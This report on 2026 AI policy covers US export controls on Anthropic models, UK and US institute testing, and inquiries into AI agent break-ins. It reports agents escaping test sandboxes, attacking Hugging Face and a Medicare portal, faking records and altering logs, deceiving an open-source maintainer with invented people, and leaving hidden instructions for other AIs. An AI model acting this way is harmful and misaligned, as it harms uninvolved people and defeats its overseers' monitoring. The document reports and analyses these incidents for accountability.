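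Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks, so the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Jassy, too, was worried about all frontier models, so it is unclear why Lutnick acted against only one company. Commentators suspected a link to the Pentagon dispute. A less sinister possible explanation is that Anthropic had publicly described its model as better at hacking than any other, which gave officials a reason to treat a hole in that model's safeguards as more serious.

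### What security experts said

On Sunday, 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, published an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the order. More than 80 people had signed by Monday and nearly 150 by Tuesday, when Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. They said the jailbreak allowed only a security review of code, which they did not consider an offensive skill.

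Their practical objection was that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Programmers use these models to find and fix flaws in their own systems before intruders exploit them. Attackers could switch to other models with similar skills, including Kimi, which Lutnick could not restrict because its weights are openly available. This argument depends on the claim that Fable 5 was not much better than the alternatives, but in that case defenders also lost little by switching. If Fable 5 was much better, defenders lost more, but so did any attackers who had found a way past its safeguards.

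The signatories included people from Google, Nvidia and Adobe, as well as academics such as the cryptographer Matthew Green. Some of their employers had a stake in the outcome, especially Google, which sells frontier models that a similar order could take offline. According to DIGIT, the signatories wanted future risk assessments to be based on scientific evaluation, follow a democratic rule-making process, give companies time to fix problems and restrict no more than safety requires.

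### How the models came back

From 12 June, Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day, and by the following Monday they were meeting in person at the Commerce Department. The department partly relented on 26 June. In a second letter, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor counted more than 100 American companies and government agencies on the list. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

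The government therefore released the version with fewer safeguards before the one with more. This makes sense if the main concern was who could use the model, since the department could check a hundred institutions but not the public.

On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 was back online the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three commitments from Anthropic that Lutnick named: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. The exact terms are not public. Anthropic published its own, longer version, in which it promised officials computing power for government tests and early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national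 security. Anthropic says some of this is a continuation of work it had been doing with the government for nearly two years.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that, it says, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic announced no change to the underlying model, but Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming because of the classifier. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that some users complained within days that Fable 5 had become worse. The extra refusals may be part of the reason.

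Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". Spencer Fane's lawyers present this as an independent test result, but they cite Anthropic's announcement. If Anthropic has described CAISI's view correctly, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick issued the order.

A classifier that blocks one technique does little about foreign military intelligence, the danger Lutnick had named on 12 June, yet by 1 July people around the world could use Fable 5 again. Lutnick's department re-evaluated the risk of diversion before lifting the order, according to Baran (2026) in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, but it gave Anthropic's commitments as the basis for its decision. The department seems to have gained more from those commitments than from the classifier.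 Officials got daily contact with the company's engineers and a promise of early access to future models, neither of which the voluntary order of 2 June required of any developer.

### Who could challenge the order

Anthropic's formal recourse was to apply for a licence from the bureau that had just imposed the restriction. The company complied and negotiated rather than suing, although it was already litigating against the Pentagon in two courts. In its statement of 12 June, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Some legislators have since drafted bills that would route such orders through a court.

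Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the export-control statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick lifted the order a week later, after 18 days in force, which left the court little to stop.

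Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives had written to Lutnick on 18 June with twelve questions. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked which technical evaluations supported his decision, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. They also pointed out that the statute on emerging technologies requires public notice and consultation between agencies, and asked whether the department had complied.

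Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, answered part of this before a House committee in July. He said that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, because "is informed" letters do not go through the process used for licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). His answer fits the regulation on military intelligence, under which the bureau sends such letters. But the four members had asked about the emerging-technology statute, which Lutnick had also invoked, and Kessler's answer does not address it.

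Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler whether Jassy's warning had prompted the order. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When she asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said that such work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's report of CAISI's opinion. CAISI may have changed its mind after the launch, or Anthropic may have quoted only the favorable part. Lutnick may also have acted mainly on the NSA's reading of Amazon's paper. The department could resolve this by publishing the evaluation.

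In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. They argue that this discretion makes the government's voluntary testing scheme coercive in practice, even though Trump's order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Kessler came close to agreeing when he was asked how the government would get the next developer to cooperate. He said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

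By September, Lutnick was satisfied with Anthropic. "They've done what we asked," he said in an interview for Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). "They're back on the right side." He was praising the company's cooperation, not the safety of its models.

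## Model testing by the British and American institutes

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about government tests whose results officials never released. The British institute, UK AISI, and its American counterpart, CAISI, routinely test frontier models with the developers' consent. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts UK AISI's government backing at £360 million, compared with about $10 million for CAISI in 2026. The British figure probably covers several years, but the gap is still wide. UK AISI has described its tests of one Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, in enough detail for an outsider to follow them.

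### How UK AISI gets a model

UK AISI examines models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The British government says little about what each developer has agreed to. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their newest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot list the models that UK AISI has not examined.

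UK AISI gets a less restricted version of a model than ordinary customers do. It can switch off the developer's filtering classifiers so that testers can see what the model could do for someone who had got past them. With the classifiers on, a failed attack might mean only that they had worked. The testers run the model as an agent on virtual machines, simulated computers that separate it from the institute's other systems.

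Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. UK AISI, the only government body outside the United States with access, released its findings six days later. It has not published how long it had access to the model.

### What the testers asked Mythos Preview to do

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the two kinds of exercise the testers used. In a "capture the flag" task, they hide a piece of data in a system with a security flaw, and the model can retrieve it only by finding and exploiting the flaw. Each task tests one skill. A "cyber range" is a simulated network in which the model has to use many such skills in sequence, as a real intruder would.

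The testers ran every exercise several times, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. They also capped the number of tokens (words and word fragments) that the model could read and write. In May they repeated the ranges with a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the results.

| Exercise | Token limit in April | Result in April | Result in May |
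|---|---|---|---|
| Expert capture-the-flag tasks, 5 runs each | 50 million | 73% success | Not given |
| "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network | 100 million | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
| "Cooling Tower", an attack on industrial control systems | 100 million | Never completed | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step test that no model before Mythos Preview had finished. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

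Ten attempts is a small sample. If the May version were no better than the April one at The Last Ones, chance would produce a gap this large in its favour nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, since no model had completed that range before.

The scores could understate or overstate the threat from the model. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the token limit, so an attacker with a larger token budget might get further. But the simulated networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* misses this distinction. It describes the evaluation as a warning that Mythos could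 break into previously secure critical infrastructure, although in April the model had failed the only industrial range.

The May results also show how quickly tests go out of date. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. If officials had approved Mythos Preview based on the April results, they would have relied on tests of a version that Anthropic improved within about a month.

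In its post on Mythos Preview, UK AISI advised possible victims of cyberattacks to install security updates, control who can log in and keep records of activity. It did not give the model a pass or fail mark or advise Anthropic on whether to release it. The post does not cover what the testers told Anthropic privately.

### When a test reached real people

UK AISI sometimes let its agents use the open internet, as well as switching off the developers' filters, to see what a capable attacker could do with a model. It used this setup in July 2026 to compare an old cyber range with a new one, in 122 runs across seven models. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of those runs went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's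 GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to strangers and left hidden instructions for other AI systems.

By these figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. These rates are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere, because the runs affected each other. One agent left accounts and public messages that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. UK AISI also could not establish when the agents understood they were dealing with real people. Even so, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute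 called the Mythos sequence its clearest example yet of an agent showing sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without being told to.

The testers had given the agents internet access to download tools, so the agents did not have to break out of a closed environment. UK AISI accepts part of the blame. It had misconfigured the task in some runs, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not succeed within the rules. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. These mistakes do not fully explain the agents' behaviour, because agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions.

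Nobody monitored the runs in real time. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert, up to three days after the first unsanctioned action. The institute says it found no evidence of harm but admits that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented harm.

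UK AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and others affected. It promised to monitor tests live, restrict internet access and search past evaluations for similar behaviour. But when an agent is cut off from the internet, testers learn less about what a real attacker could do with it.

Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to have their models tested, but the maintainer had not agreed to take part. Tests by other organisations can also endanger outsiders. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that another testing organisation disclosed similar incidents on the same day, 4 August, and that the models had sometimes compromised outside systems.

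UK AISI published its mistakes in more detail than many companies would, but the account is still its own investigation of itself. It planned an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but had not settled the scope when it published. On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months and that the institute had then proposed a date when members would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

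### CAISI's agreements

CAISI has a similar arrangement with American developers. It renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports. On 5 May 2026 it made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its tests focus on whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

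By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. CAISI can test in classified settings, which UK AISI's published reports do not mention, and can bring in specialists from across the government through the TRAINS Taskforce. A nuclear weapons expert, for example, can ask a model questions that would be unsafe to publish.

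The same secrecy makes CAISI's work hard to judge from outside. NIST gave the number of evaluations but not their results, and described the effect on developers only as "voluntary product improvements". The public learned CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic, the company CAISI had tested.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a second channel for testing, with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, at its centre. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave them 60 days to design it with the developers. The process has four steps:

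1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with classified tests, and the NSA's director decides whether it is above the threshold.
3. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose which partners get the model early, so that they can use it to strengthen their defences.

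Biden's reporting requirement depended on how much computation went into training, which a developer can calculate for itself. Trump's order depends on what a model can do, which makes more sense as a measure of danger but requires someone to test the model first. The order considers only hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could help design a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at breaking into computers, though CAISI could still examine such a model under its own agreements.

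The time limit was a compromise. An earlier draft in May would have allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). For comparison, UK AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview within a week of the announcement, but a newer version of Anthropic's model did noticeably better a month later.

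Trump attached no consequence to a bad test result. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that he expressly ruled out using the order to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models, and that the White House denied it was overseeing AI models at all. A developer could therefore release a model after the 30 days even if the NSA's tests produced alarming results.

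In practice it would be taking a risk, because the order also left every agency's existing legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI did this at the administration's request, before officials had finished designing the voluntary framework. OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

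Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in form but stresses how extensive a structure it sets up. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that by September concern was growing about the framework's lack of transparency.

### The model that Britain did not get

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved partners only. It did not submit the model to UK AISI beforehand, although it gave access to similar American organisations. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity, two areas in which governments have good reason to want models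 tested.

Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit. The company declined to comment to the Financial Times, which broke the story. The week before, it had said it was coordinating with the American government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language summary, *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model.

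The British government played the matter down in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. De Zoete wrote to Byrne that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. That answers the charge that Anthropic had singled out Britain, but it does not explain why a government tester should have to wait for access alongside foreign customers.

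Later that month, news reports supported the suspicion of American involvement. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day that OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites Politico's sources as saying that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies to keep their new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official said the reason was that "they're American companies", and added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) also quotes the first remark.

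If so, the policy still let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of September. American officials may have finished with Astra sooner. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that the White House's request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, but neither Anthropic nor the White House publicly confirmed the link in LBC's or Bloomberg's accounts.

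On 12 October, after lobbying Washington, Narayan announced that UK AISI would again test leading models before release. He said the institute was already evaluating the latest generation and named one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He did not say whether Mythos 5.1 was among the others. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

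### What consent gains and loses

A willing developer supplies unreleased models with their safeguards switched off, and its engineers can help testers get the best performance from them. That help matters because a model's score depends on the tools it has, how many tokens it may use and whether the testers have set it up properly. A company forced to hand over a model might provide the minimum and leave officials to work out the rest, which could make the model look safer than it is.

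The British government has seen little need to make testing compulsory. When a parliamentarian asked in July 2025 whether UK AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). But a regulator that oversees a model only once a bank or hospital is using it cannot examine it before release.

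Because testing requires consent, a developer can choose when to be examined. There is no published record of a company refusing UK AISI because it feared a bad result, and Anthropic's withholding of Mythos 5.1 may not be such a case. But a company with something to hide could do what Anthropic did. It could withhold one model without giving a reason, keep cooperating on others, and face a few days of unfavourable news. Refusing the American government looks riskier than refusing the British one, now that developers have seen what the Commerce Department can do.

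A British law requiring access might not have given UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 in September. If the White House had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, the company would have had to disobey one of the two governments, and Washington has more power over an American firm. Such a law would be more useful against a developer that had its own reasons to refuse. It could also require a company to explain a refusal, which UK AISI could not do.

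Neither institute has ever had the power to compel testing, so the fear that compulsion would make testers lose access remains untested at both. Only one documented case shows the weakness of relying on consent, and Britain regained early access to new models within six weeks. Some proposals for compulsory testing would combine the two methods by keeping voluntary cooperation and adding a legal duty for companies that refuse.

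## Legislators' inquiries into the break-ins of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their own agents had broken into other organisations' computers during training or testing. Like UK AISI's July tests, these incidents involved people who had never agreed to take part. Legislators in the United States and Australia tried to find out how the break-ins had happened and why some victims had heard about them so late. They worked mainly through letters and hearings, and most of what they learned came from the companies.

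### What happened, and who noticed

The largest incident was the attack on Hugging Face, an American company that runs a platform where developers store and share code. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment that should have kept them off the internet, but they got out. About 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board they improvised on OpenAI's infrastructure, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. These figures come from outside investigators' reports, which the Texas Democrat Greg Casar summarised in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Casar (2026), agents also faked records of their actions and tried to alter logs, and none alerted a human.

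The agent that broke into an Australian government website had the more ordinary task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

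Anthropic's three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises run with Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a "misunderstanding" between the two companies had left the test environment connected. The models broke into three real organisations using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, as Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

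| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the victim learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed on 10 September | Late September, from the prime minister |
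| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | After a review that began on 23 July | Anthropic had contacted two by 30 July and was still trying to reach the third | 30 July |

The dates of the Hugging Face attack and of OpenAI's discovery come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

Hugging Face was the only one of these victims known to have noticed the intruders itself. Two of the three organisations that Claude entered told Anthropic they had not detected anything. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching its records after the Hugging Face attack. Much of what the public knows about that summer's break-ins therefore came to light because Hugging Face was monitoring its own systems and published what it saw.

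OpenAI's search found more incidents. By early October the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents did things their users had not intended (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). In late September it also disclosed that agents had "interacted in unexpected ways" with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, in the wording of CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. That wording could describe a break-in or something much milder.

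The search covers about 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI uses its own models to do most of the reading, which it says costs more than $500,000 a day. No legislature could repeat the search, even with a copy of the data.

### Seventeen questions for Anthropic

The first congressional letter was bipartisan and friendly. On 31 July, Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI that they looked forward to working with the industry to understand the limits of its safeguards.

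On 10 August, Rep. Casar and other House Democrats sent separate letters to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Next Web, 29 members signed the letter to OpenAI and 22 signed the one to Anthropic. In a third letter, which the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) also published, members asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. They needed Johnson, a Republican, because the minority party does not control House committees.

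The letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), has 17 numbered questions, most in several parts. The members also wanted Anthropic to release its logs to the public. They set a deadline of 24 August, and Anthropic replied that day. On 2 September Casar, now signing alone, called the reply "insufficient" and said the company had failed to fully answer a majority of the questions. The table covers six of the main questions. Its second and third columns are based on the follow-up letter by Casar (2026), who had his own reasons to stress the gaps in Anthropic's reply.

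| What the members asked | What Anthropic answered | What Casar said was missing |
|---|---|---|
| When did each incident happen, and when did Anthropic learn of it? | The earliest was in April; the review of transcripts began on 23 July | Whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity before then |
| Were there other incidents? | It had reviewed 141,006 test runs | Which models, tests and dates the runs covered, and whether these three incidents were the only ones |
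| How often in the past year had a model in internal use acted outside its permitted environment? | Nothing | The number, who was told, and which internal systems such a model could reach |
| Did the models really believe that the internet was simulated? | Mythos 5 had persuaded itself that it was in a simulation; follow-up experiments were under way or done | The results of the experiments, the task prompts and what the models' reasoning showed |
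| How did Claude try to get real money for its task? | No full answer | The methods, and how close it came |
| Would Anthropic guarantee that this could not happen again? | The safeguards on its public models "would have prevented" the behaviour | A commitment, and logs with which outsiders could test that claim |

The letter's question about what the models believed is its most technical and probably its most important. Anthropic had classified the incidents as operational failures, meaning that people had set up the tests badly, rather than alignment failures, in which a model pursues something its developer does not want. That classification depended on the models having believed that nothing they touched was real.

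The evidence for that was the text the models wrote while working through the task. The members pointed out that Anthropic's own researchers had found such text often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether the company had looked for other evidence, for example by examining the model's internal activity or rerunning the test with one detail changed.

Anthropic's reply made its classification look weaker. It said Mythos 5 correctly recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment was real, but then persuaded itself that the environment was not real. Casar objected that the members had been worried about exactly this, a model that could reason its way past a correct conclusion. A faulty test environment explains how Mythos 5 got onto the internet, but not why it chose the more convenient belief after seeing the danger.

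Casar had also asked whether Anthropic could now say that the three incidents were the only ones. Later in September the company disclosed a fourth and revised its explanation of the causes.

Some of his other complaints are weaker. No developer can honestly guarantee that an incident will never recur, so Anthropic's silence on that point is little reason to criticize it. The members also asked Anthropic to publish the logs, but this might help others attack the victims' systems. A request to give the logs to Congress in confidence would have been harder to refuse.

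### What the reports on OpenAI gave legislators to work with

OpenAI answered the letter addressed to it on 31 August, largely by referring the members to material already public. This included OpenAI's report, a conference talk, and an assessment by METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations whose investigators the company had allowed to examine the attack.

Casar criticized the terms of that access. The investigators had six days of supervised access. They did not see everything the models had written and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the message boards that agents had used since May and a reported compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators had used AI to help them read the material and warned that they could not rule out errors in that analysis. METR listed as an open question whether the attack was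 part of a broader pattern.

Casar took his strongest points from the reports he was criticising. They showed that agents had first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May, and that the company's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. Each time, OpenAI let the evaluations continue. OpenAI also acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed the agents' unauthorised communication in late May, but that nobody had escalated it.

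Casar then raised these admissions with Anthropic. He asked whether its staff had missed similar signs, whether it would hold back comparable training runs, and whether it would publish a report as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic had already agreed to an independent review by METR. OpenAI's disclosures gave its critics a standard to apply to Anthropic, though disclosing so much may mainly give critics grounds to criticize the company that does it.

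According to Casar, OpenAI did not answer the members' questions about how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, what had happened to the credentials and data they took, or whether it had told any government agency. There is a separate dispute over whether Californian or European law required OpenAI to report the attack. Casar gave both companies until 15 September to answer in full.

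### Senator Hawley's inquiry

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Disaster Management subcommittee, wrote to Altman on 9 September that he was opening an investigation in light of "new, disturbing evidence". He asked 16 questions and requested internal communications, technical information and company policies by 1 October, according to *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) and *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026).

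Hawley's main charge was that OpenAI had been "reckless" to keep testing after its researchers knew that agents were misbehaving. The dates in the reports partly support him, since three warnings preceded the attack, though staff who saw each one in isolation may not have understood what it meant. He also complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its report and given the outside investigators too little to work with. An OpenAI spokesperson told Kapko that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed account.

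Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Altman on the same day. In his letter (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2026), he cited new evidence that agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate with each other. He was also troubled by reports that changes at OpenAI had made its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, harder to audit and more prone to deception. TechSpot reported that he wanted answers by 24 September.

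Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his own deadline. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that agents now do so much work so quickly that people often cannot supervise them in detail, so companies use other AI systems to watch them. He asked the government and the companies to publish more about incidents and how well safeguards work. His testimony had unusual weight because METR, unlike the senators, had seen some of OpenAI's records. But OpenAI had set the terms of that access, and METR depends on developers' cooperation for much of its work.

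The senators spent much of the hearing on remedies. Hawley wanted AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers, so that they would have to pay when a faulty product hurts someone. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said that voluntary measures could not protect critical infrastructure. Blumenthal dismissed the previous day's White House Accord because a company could stop feeling "morally bound". Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

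Liability would help with one problem that the letters could not solve, because a victim that sues can usually demand the defendant's relevant documents, and a judge can enforce the demand. But a victim has to know about a break-in before it can sue, and most of the organisations in these cases learned of theirs from the developer.

### The Australian inquiry

Australia's federal parliament set up a joint select committee on AI in August, before anyone in the government knew about the Medicare breach. The committee had members from both main parties. Its chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the breach "utterly unacceptable" when OpenAI appeared before the committee in Sydney on 6 October.

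Altman declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began by apologizing. Kwon conceded that OpenAI's response "was not good enough" and that the company should have told the victims much sooner. He said it had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and had since learned that a partial warning is better than none. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not reported it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) adds that Kwon promised immediate notice of future breaches and a review of agents' activity going back to November 2025.

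Kwon described the break-in as "not super-sophisticated" and suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. This was awkward advice for OpenAI to give, but it was reasonable in the portal's case. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had not found the flaw, and an intruder with worse intentions could have used it too.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, testified at the same hearing that the company knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites, a claim the committee could not check.

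On 23 November, the minister responsible for Services Australia, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. The documents show that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, four weeks before it told anyone in Australia. Its warning went to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where it arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September. Staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later.

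The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email. A duty on developers to report quickly would have shortened the delay before that email, but not the nine days after it.

The documents also show that officials were worried about publicity. The agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, said he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without the government's consent. A briefing for the minister rated the incident "low impact" and said there was no evidence that anyone had accessed "data". OpenAI's earlier email was more alarming, saying that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. Legislators investigating the incident may need to question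 their own government as closely as the company.

Unlike the American legislators, Services Australia's staff could check the portal's own logs for anything the agent had done that OpenAI had left out of its account.

The committee sent early advice to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 12 October. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also recommended that developers report incidents within clear deadlines, and that companies training new models in Australia give the country's security agencies early access to them. Early access would not be required from companies that train their models elsewhere, even though an agent can enter an Australian website from anywhere.

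Albanese's government ran its own rapid review in parallel. On 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One recommendation was to consider mandatory reporting of safety incidents within a fixed time, and another raised the option of a "failure to prevent" offence.

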